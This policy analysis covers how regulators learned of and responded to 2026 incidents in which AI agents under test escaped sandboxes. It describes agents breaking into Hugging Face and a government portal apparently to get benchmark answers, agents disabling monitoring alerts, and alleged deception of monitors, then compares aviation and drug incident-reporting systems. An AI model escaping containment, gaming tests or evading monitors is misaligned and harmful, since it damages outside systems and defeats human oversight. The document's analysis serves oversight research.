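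The AI Office has good practical reasons to prefer discussion to formal requests. An engineer can explain in an hour why a test failed, whereas a formal request may produce a carefully worded letter from a law firm six weeks later. Companies are also likely to be franker in a discussion. And the office doesn't have enough staff to confront a dozen of the world's richest companies at once.

In November, the AI policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they called on EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims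 about, for example, computing power and test results.

The critics' second point is stronger. The Commission has had its powers for four months and is still reading the first replies, so it is too early to blame it for not having fined anyone. But even if it has a complete set of replies, it won't know whether the companies' safeguards work unless it can check them. An early evaluation of one widely used model would test the new access rules and the Office's staff. It needn't imply that the company had done anything wrong, since Article 92 also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risk.

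Cooperation works better for improving a test, which benefits both officials and engineers, than for establishing how many times a company's agents escaped, since the company has an interest in a narrow answer. The fine for misleading information is also tied to requests under Article 91, so it may not cover what a company says in an informal meeting. The Office would do better to ask for facts about incidents in a formal request from the start.

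Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge this supervision. The public learned about the November questions because Virkkunen mentioned them to four journalists in Lisbon, and the Commission has not published the companies' answers. The Commission has good reasons to protect the details, but those reasons hardly apply to totals, such as how many incident reports arrived and how many led to further questions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already publishes yearly figures on incidents in other industries.

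## What did regulators do when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over the following months, OpenAI disclosed more similar incidents, and Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed some of their own. There is no public evidence that any American authority first heard of these incidents through a mandatory report. In the Hugging Face case, California concluded that its law didn't require a report, and its Attorney General later sued OpenAI under much older laws.

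### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from outside systems, but they reached the internet and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for the answers.

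Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It announced the incident the next day (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A tighter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, because Hugging Face had told the public before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

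In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The company also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Two outside groups, METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published findings the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face's investigators thought they were trying to get the answers.

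California's officials could read all of this online, and it was far more than the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires. They could also see that two investigations reached different conclusions about the agents' motive, which they would not have learned from OpenAI's account alone.

### Why OpenAI didn't have to report it

California said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 9 September 2026). The attack clearly doesn't meet three of the four branches of the law's definition of a reportable incident.

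The first branch covers access to a model's weights, and the third covers loss of control. Both require a death or injury, and nobody was hurt, so neither applied, even though OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents. Hugging Face stores the weights of many models, but its investigators reported no access to customers' models beyond the five datasets.

The second branch covers catastrophic risks that materialise. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but nobody has reported losses anywhere near the scale the branch requires.

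It is harder to tell whether the fourth branch, on models that deceive their developers, applies. Escaping through a flaw in a sandbox subverts a control, but it isn't necessarily deceptive. OpenAI's agents were in a test, but the exception for tests might not apply because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, not to provoke deception.

Finally, the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the attack showed no increase in risk. The state's conclusion is therefore easiest to defend by arguing that the agents broke out without deceiving anyone.

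California Attorney General Rob Bonta has since alleged, in a complaint against OpenAI, that its models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", the Associated Press reported. He was describing OpenAI's models in general, not specifically the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But if he can prove that those agents deceived OpenAI's monitors, the state may have been too quick to decide that the attack wasn't reportable.

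SB 53 was narrowed in 2025, which probably made a difference here. The July 2025 draft covered loss of control that damaged property, and the cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's servers might have been enough to qualify. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, called it a mistake to have settled for a law that didn't cover the attack. New York and Illinois use the same definition as the enacted SB 53, so their new offices would be no more entitled to a report if such an attack happened in January 2027.

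It is less clear how much a report would have helped, because OpenAI went public on 21 July, before one would have been due. SB 53, had it applied, would have given OpenAI until 4 August, and New York's 72-hour rule would have given it until about 23 July. A report to Cal OES would mainly have required the state to review the incident and allowed the state to include it in its first annual summary.

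### What the attorneys general did

State attorneys general started investigating without waiting for a report. By 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 of them had written to its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to preserve everything related to the break-in. Cal OES could not have ordered this under SB 53. Iowa's Brenna Bird led the group, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely.

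Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, was next to open an investigation, on 21 August, and subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

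Alabama has no equivalent of SB 53, yet it had issued a subpoena before California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a report by Politico. He also had unusual influence over OpenAI because, when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with the company that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. California has no such agreement with most other developers, so his access to OpenAI may be a poor guide to how an investigation of another company would go.

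At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents well beyond the one involving Hugging Face. In his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he also asked anyone with information about similar incidents to contact his office. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic.

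Federal inquiries have moved more slowly. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, is conducting an industry-wide investigation. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, described the investigation as following the Hugging Face attack and warned that such investigations can take years. However, Axios reported that the FTC had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack may have added to an existing inquiry instead of causing it. Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into the breach in September. The United States has no federal counterpart to SB 53, so the FTC and Hawley have to rely on public information and whatever they can get companies to hand over.

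### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, Bonta filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it oversees. Reuters described the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. No court has tested the allegations.

*California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaint makes two claims, one of them under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company let agents use other organisations' systems without permission.

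The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. States have traditionally made this kind of claim over problems like polluted water and blocked roads. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value.

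Neither claim is brought under SB 53. The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisances. Bonta could have tried to allege breaches of SB 53 through the unfair competition claim, but press accounts of the complaint describe misleading statements and unauthorised access instead.

He had good reasons to prefer the older laws. The state had already said that the attack wasn't reportable, which made it hard to sue OpenAI for failing to report it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk was also hard to apply, because a promise of "constant oversight" might be misleading without having much to do with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

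Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, and the total could be far higher if they counted each person who had seen a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

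Bonta's more important request is for a court order changing how OpenAI tests and monitors its models. To get one, he will want to show that the danger continues, and he points to an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced tighter security. An agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. International Business Times UK reported that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

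### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty

Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but told his office there had been more than 80. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed no more than a third of them.

Bonta's press release calls the Hugging Face incident one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but as Rijo points out, the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The count might include an agent that briefly reached a website it wasn't supposed to visit. The public can't tell how many of the undisclosed incidents were that minor because, according to Bonta, OpenAI hasn't answered his detailed questions about them.

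The loss-of-control branch of SB 53 would require a report on any of the 80 only if somebody was hurt. A rule covering every loss of control could have brought Cal OES more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone, and the agency would have needed a serious triage process to find the worst ones.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (quoted by CyberScoop and relayed in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). If that description is fair, the figure of 80 may have come from a conversation with OpenAI rather than from subpoenaed documents.

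OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reported that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and notices to affected organisations.

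This reply is partly persuasive, because other developers have had similar incidents and OpenAI has published a great deal about the Hugging Face incident. But that unusually detailed report doesn't explain why more than 50 other incidents were missing from the public count.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the lawsuit's *discovery* stage, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, might reveal more about what happened. OpenAI could fight individual requests, but it would have to justify its refusals to a judge. The public might still learn little if the two sides settled before trial.

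### How the authorities found out

The Australian case is the clearest example of a late warning. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal with health statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public data. OpenAI reportedly knew about this by August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten weeks after the break-in.

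New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a much faster report to the state if it had applied and had covered the incident. The American state laws require developers to tell a regulator about an incident, but they contain no general duty to tell the victim, who usually has the most urgent need to know.

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It found this while reviewing its models' behaviour, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

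| Incident | When it happened | How the authorities learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | The victim's public disclosure on 16 July, then OpenAI's announcement on 21 July |
| **Australian Medicare portal** (OpenAI) | June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| **US government websites** (OpenAI) | Summer | OpenAI's voluntary disclosure in late September |
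| **Outside chatbot** (OpenAI) | 20 September | OpenAI's voluntary disclosure within days |
| **The rest of the 80-plus** (OpenAI) | Not public | OpenAI's statement to California's Attorney General during his investigation |
| **Break-ins at outside organisations** (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic's voluntary disclosures in July and September |
| **Other incidents** (Google and Meta) | 2026 | The companies' voluntary disclosures |

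The European Commission may be an exception, since OpenAI and Anthropic told its officials about their agents' break-ins before the public knew. Some of those early messages may have been mandatory reports, although the companies might say they were voluntary.

In the United States, regulators depended mostly on companies to disclose breakouts voluntarily. Reuters found that developers often did so weeks or months after the breakouts happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Some of the delay was probably because companies didn't know about the breakouts, rather than because they were hiding them. OpenAI searched its records much more thoroughly after the Hugging Face attack than before, so a legal duty to report what it knew would have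 led it to disclose little in June.

Employees could in principle have warned the state earlier, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI discouraged its staff from speaking up about safety. SB 53's whistleblower protections also wouldn't have covered many of the people who might have noticed a problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the law for leaving out contractors, external auditors and employees whose jobs don't involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. For example, an infrastructure engineer who noticed strange traffic leaving a sandbox might not be protected.

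Mandatory reporting may have produced results that the table doesn't show, because reports to Cal OES are confidential. If developers had filed ten reports and staff had resolved each within a week, the table would look the same. Outsiders know only about incidents that a victim, a researcher or the company itself made public, which makes public routes look more important than confidential ones.

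At least one incident may have led to a confidential report. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This closely resembles the earlier hypothetical about a model that altered its own logs. If the incident met the conditions of the fourth branch, SB 53 required OpenAI to report it to Cal OES. Only the company and a few officials would know whether OpenAI did so or decided that the incident didn't qualify.

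The number of disclosures is also poor evidence of which developer is most dangerous, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more escapes than one that doesn't. A company under subpoena has to be more careful about its count. OpenAI's figure of 80 might reflect unusually risky testing, an unusually thorough search, or both. The other developers haven't published comparable totals.

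On 16 September, OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This goes well beyond what SB 53 requires. OpenAI can abandon the framework at any time, but if it breaks the promise while the framework is in effect, Bonta could try to treat the promise as a misleading statement under the Unfair Competition Law.

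Bonta's lawsuit may make other companies less willing to offer such promises. He drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and a rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that anything their company discloses voluntarily could be used as evidence against it. The gap between 27 and 80 also gives them a reason to worry about staying silent, but only if they expect an investigator to ask for the full number. A clear duty to report these incidents would remove much of this calculation, since a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

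## How do aviation and medicine turn incident reports into safety findings?

Regulators of frontier AI can borrow a good deal from how aviation handles incident reports, and less from how medicine does. A pilot who reports her own mistake may give the regulator evidence against her, as may an AI developer that discloses an escaped agent. Since 1976, American pilots have therefore sent their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the regulator waives most penalties for those who report promptly. Medicine relies more on volume, using statistics to search millions of reports for suspicious patterns.

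### One pilot's report

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was set up because one airline's safety warning did not reach the others. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that airlines then had no system for sharing such details with one another.

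Suppose a pilot taxiing in heavy rain at Los Angeles strays onto closed pavement because she can't make out the painted X that marks it. She fills in NASA's online form, which takes about half an hour. Two analysts read her report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and decide how urgent it is and whether it needs fuller study. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. If a controller has reported the same event, the analysts combine the two accounts into one record.

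An analyst may then phone the pilot. She might have written only that the X was hard to see, and the analyst can ask whether its paint had worn away, water had covered it, or it was too far from where she was looking. The airport would need to do something different in each case.

NASA has to make that call before it removes her identity. Her name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy, so she can prove that she reported, but nobody at NASA can look up who she was. The analysts also delete identifying details from her account and assign standard codes to it so that researchers can find similar events. After a final check, NASA adds the record to a database that anyone can search online, and destroys the original.

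When a report reveals a hazard, ASRS alerts whoever can fix it, but it can't order a repair. In 2023 it sent a notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles. The airport replied that the area met the standard, but that it would still repaint and enlarge the X marking and move it closer to the runway edge.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, and NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* estimates about 126,000 a year. Airlines forward roughly 85% of reports from their internal systems. The processing contract costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report. Most reports get only a brief classification, and ASRS has issued about one alert for every 280 reports since it began. Much of the analysts' skill therefore lies in choosing which reports to examine further.

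NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several important changes, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Why pilots trust it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA because it recognised that its enforcement role would discourage pilots from reporting, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

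Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from one, to penalise a pilot. The exceptions are crimes and accidents, which NASA refers to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
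- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

This promise is much narrower than an amnesty. If a controller saw the pilot's mistake, he can report it to the FAA, which can investigate using his evidence, but the pilot can use her dated strip to avoid the penalty. She therefore has a reason to report even a mistake that others saw, and to do so while she still remembers it well.

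### One crash at a time

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents individually and in depth. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because the department's own rules and oversight might have contributed to an accident. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 1,436 investigation reports and 131 new safety recommendations for that year.

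On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress, shows how investigators worked from the evidence to their conclusions. They started by ruling out causes, finding that both crews were qualified, both aircraft were mechanically sound, and the weather was clear.

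The investigators also found that a staff shortage hadn't forced the supervisor to have one controller handle both helicopters and airliners. The tower had fewer staff than its target, but enough controllers were there that night to split the job between two people. Hiring more controllers wouldn't necessarily have prevented the collision.

Other findings led directly to recommendations. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner. The helicopter's cockpit recorder showed that a crew member had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". Based on this evidence, the NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt technology to alert controllers or crews when transmissions might have blocked one another.

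The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but it records what happens to each one. Recipients have carried out 82% of the roughly 13,000 recommendations it has closed. Federal law also bars parties from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which helps keep the search for causes separate from disputes over who should pay.

Aviation's warning systems had failed before the collision. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other near the airport. Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time.

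According to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an account of the board's final meeting, the FAA had mostly reviewed these encounters one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The FAA still had plenty of reports, but it needed to use them to assess whether the helicopter route itself was dangerous. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the agency failed to act on warnings from local controllers.

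### Searching drug reports for signals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives far too many reports to study each one as an ASRS analyst would. By 2014 it was getting about two million a year about drugs, devices, food and other products, according to an FDA white paper on data mining. The agency uses software to look for *signals*, meaning side effects reported unusually often for a particular product.

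The basic measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR. Suppose the FDA has 500 reports about drug X, of which 20 mention liver injury, and 10,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 100 mention liver injury.

| | Liver injury | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug X** | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
| **All other drugs** | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/500) / (100/10,000) = 4% / 1% = 4

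Liver injury makes up four times as large a share of drug X's reports as of the other drugs' reports, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 4. If the shares were equal, drug X would have five reports of liver injury instead of 20. Analysts often consider a PRR of at least 2 worth investigating if it is based on three or more cases and passes a statistical test.

The PRR is unreliable when reports are scarce. If a rarely used drug had only five reports and one mentioned liver injury, that single report would give it a PRR of 20. For routine work, the FDA therefore prefers a method that pulls scores based on few reports towards 1, which indicates no association. If a side effect appears with a drug 10,000 times as often as expected, but in only one report, the adjusted score is close to 1. With 20 reports, a tenfold excess can stand out. This prevents many false alarms, but it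 also discounts a single early report that an expert might find alarming.

A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that drug X quadruples the risk of liver injury. Doctors might prescribe it mostly to people whose livers are already failing, or a news story might have prompted patients to report. The ratio can also rise without any additional liver injuries. If doctors stopped reporting half of drug X's other side effects, b would fall from 480 to 240 and the PRR would rise to 7.7.

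Incident reports can be misleading, as they were for the blood thinner Pradaxa. After it went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency then compared medical and insurance records for new users of Pradaxa and of warfarin, an older blood thinner, and announced in 2012 that bleeding didn't seem to be more common with Pradaxa. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they probably saw less reason to report bleeding in patients taking it.

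Sometimes the follow-up confirms the signal. Data mining linked the weight-loss supplement Hydroxycut to unusual levels of liver damage. As in the earlier case, the FDA used the signal only to decide what to investigate. According to the FDA white paper, investigators then read patients' clinical records and found that the timing of the damage was consistent with Hydroxycut as the cause. In most cases they could find no other explanation. The manufacturer recalled the product in 2009.

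### The missing denominator

The FDA can't calculate how risky a drug is from reports alone, because reports don't show how many people took it. Twenty injuries would be a rate of one in 500 among 10,000 patients, but one in 500,000 among 10 million. The FDA has to get the number of people exposed, called the *denominator*, from other sources, such as prescription data or its Sentinel system, which analyses insurance claims and health records.

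Drug regulators don't know the true number of injuries, because doctors and patients report so few of them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with a fuller count of side effects. In the median study, 94% went unreported. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 injuries. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so the real number could easily be anywhere from 110 to 1,000. Regulators can't fix this by multiplying every count by the same factor, because reporting varies from drug to drug and rises with publicity.

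### The device reports that few people saw

Reporting on medical devices has had even worse problems. In 1986, the Government Accountability Office (then the General Accounting Office) found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious problems were less likely to reach the agency. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

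The FDA also missed patterns in reports it did receive. The wires in one type of implanted defibrillator, the Sprint Fidelis, could break and give patients needless shocks. FDA staff noticed the problem in January 2007. According to the FDA, a later analysis found that data mining could have detected it in March 2006, ten months earlier. The comparison is a little unfair because the later analysts knew which device to look for, but patients continued to receive the faulty wires during those ten months.

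Many other reports never reached the public database. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report on each. This reduced paperwork, but the FDA kept the summaries in an internal database that many doctors had never heard of. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had filed at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016.

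In 2016, for example, the public database received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public figures would not have known how common the problem was. The FDA ended the programme within months of Jewett's article and released records of 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. In 2021 it tightened its rules for staplers used inside the body.

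Medical device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction, but they send many reports late. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) found that roughly 9% of about 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022 arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

### What frontier AI could borrow

The easiest ASRS practice to copy is having someone who knows the work read each report and phone its author. Cal OES could do this without a new law. The call would be most useful if the analyst could speak to an engineer who saw the incident, not only to the company's lawyer.

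*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups: the system itself, the context in which it was working, and errors in how it understood or carried out a task. In the earlier example of a model that altered its logs, training might have rewarded the model for avoiding the monitor's warnings, someone might have planted an instruction in a file it read, or it might have misunderstood a request to tidy up old logs. As with the pilot and the painted X, the remedy depends on the cause. The paper recommends that developers keep activity logs and information about an agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. Without these records, an analyst who phones to ask about an incident may get little more than a guess at its cause.

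Aviation's protection for people who report near misses would also work for AI. ASRS accepts reports of any hazard, however minor, while SB 53 covers very few near misses. Even if California widens mandatory reporting, it could add a voluntary channel for lesser events and promise not to use those reports against the people who submit them.

NASA's smaller programme for railways may be a better guide for an AI reporting system than ASRS. It protects workers from discipline by their employers as well as from government penalties, under agreements that railway companies sign with the federal regulator. An AI engineer who worried about an experiment could use a similar channel without having to accuse her employer of breaking the law. NASA expects about 4,000 railway reports a year and puts the contract at about $3 million, or $750 a report, which is over 30 times as much as for aviation. A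 small system still needs skilled staff and secure computers, so an AI version would look expensive per report even if its total cost were modest.

Separating learning from enforcement matters more, and the states have only partly done it. Developers in California report to a neutral agency, Cal OES, but SB 53 doesn't limit how the Attorney General uses any reports that Cal OES passes on. Those developers therefore lack the promise of limited enforcement use that makes pilots trust NASA with their reports. Illinois has the least separation of the three states because its Attorney General receives every incident report.

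California could offer developers protections similar to the FAA's. The Attorney General would agree not to use a prompt voluntary report in court or seek penalties for an inadvertent breach, but could still investigate using logs, subpoenas and witnesses. The protections shouldn't cover incidents that caused serious harm, just as ASRS doesn't protect pilots after accidents. They could also exclude mandatory reports, so that developers wouldn't gain immunity merely by doing what the law already requires.

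In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim compared nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They treated what happens after a report arrives as a separate design choice, alongside who receives it and whether reporting is mandatory. The state laws leave that choice almost entirely to the office that receives the report.

The worst AI incidents would justify an investigation like the NTSB's. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, investigated the Hugging Face attack in a fairly similar way, but neither can issue a subpoena. The investigators disagreed about the agents' motive. An official board could have demanded more evidence about it and published its reasons for preferring one explanation.

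The NTSB has already investigated a failure of machine perception, in a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board named the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but it also blamed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's poor oversight. An investigation of an escaped AI agent would similarly need to examine the sandbox, the staff monitoring the agent and the regulator, as well as the model.

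The FDA's statistical screening is much less useful for AI incident reports, because there are so few of them. Of the databases that the white paper lists the FDA as mining, the smallest, which covers food, cosmetics and supplements, held about 40,500 reports, and the agency left out databases that were too small. Cal OES may receive a few dozen filings a year. If one developer had sent five incident reports, two of them about altered logs, and all other developers had sent 20 in total, one of them about altered logs, the PRR would be 8. Reclassifying a single report could halve it. Officials would have to learn from so few reports by reading them closely.

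AI developers have an advantage over doctors because their computers can count how often people and agents use a model. To get the denominator that the FDA lacks, a regulator could ask a company how many agent sessions it ran, as well as how many went wrong. Twenty escapes in 1,000 sessions would be far more worrying than 20 in 10 million. The count wouldn't reveal escapes that nobody noticed, and it wouldn't cover open-weight models running on other people's machines.

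### Doubts about the comparison

The most practical objection is that anonymity doesn't work in an industry as small as AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but if a report describes an unusual unreleased model, competitors might soon work out which company it came from, even with the name removed. A public database of individual AI incidents would therefore be risky. The office that receives the reports could still share the technical lesson without describing the incident. For example, it could warn every developer that a model had found a way to edit a certain kind of log.

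It is less clear that a company deserves the forgiveness a pilot gets. A pilot is usually aboard the plane her mistake endangers, and she reports as an individual. A developer can discuss with its lawyers whether reporting is to its advantage, and it may have accepted the risk to release a model sooner. OpenAI didn't intend the Hugging Face break-in, but it did choose to run the main model with reduced safeguards. A waiver for "inadvertent" violations would have to specify whether it depends on what the company intended or on the safeguards it chose. It should probably depend on the safeguards, because the company could control those.

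Hospitals also tried to copy aviation's incident reporting, with disappointing results. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in both fields, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that healthcare had put too much effort into collecting many reports and too little into investigating them and making improvements. The new AI offices could easily repeat this mistake if they treat a high number of reports as a sign of success.

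Finally, AI may change too quickly for long investigations. The NTSB took a year to investigate the Washington collision, and in that time a developer might replace a model twice. But the board issued its first urgent recommendations after 37 days, and an AI investigator could do the same. The findings would often still apply after the model was replaced, because developers tend to reuse sandboxes, monitoring tools and training methods. Investigators of AI incidents can also put the same model back in the same situation a thousand times to see how often it goes wrong, which is impossible after a plane crash.

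## Can a small number of reports give early warning?

An office that receives a few incident reports a year can't learn much by counting them. It can learn more by working out how close each incident came to serious harm, as American nuclear regulators have done for more than 40 years. But California doesn't ask developers for the details this requires, so the earliest warnings may come from developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally.

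### What two reports or five can show

Suppose Cal OES receives no incident reports in a year. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ a year, the yearly count follows a *Poisson distribution*, and the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ). That chance is about 5% when λ is 3, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate after one year with no reports is about three incidents a year.

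Regulators can learn even less about catastrophic risk from a single year without a catastrophe. If one happened every ten years on average, about nine years in ten would pass without one.

Now suppose two reports arrive in the first year and five in the second. If the true rate is two a year, the chance of five or more is:

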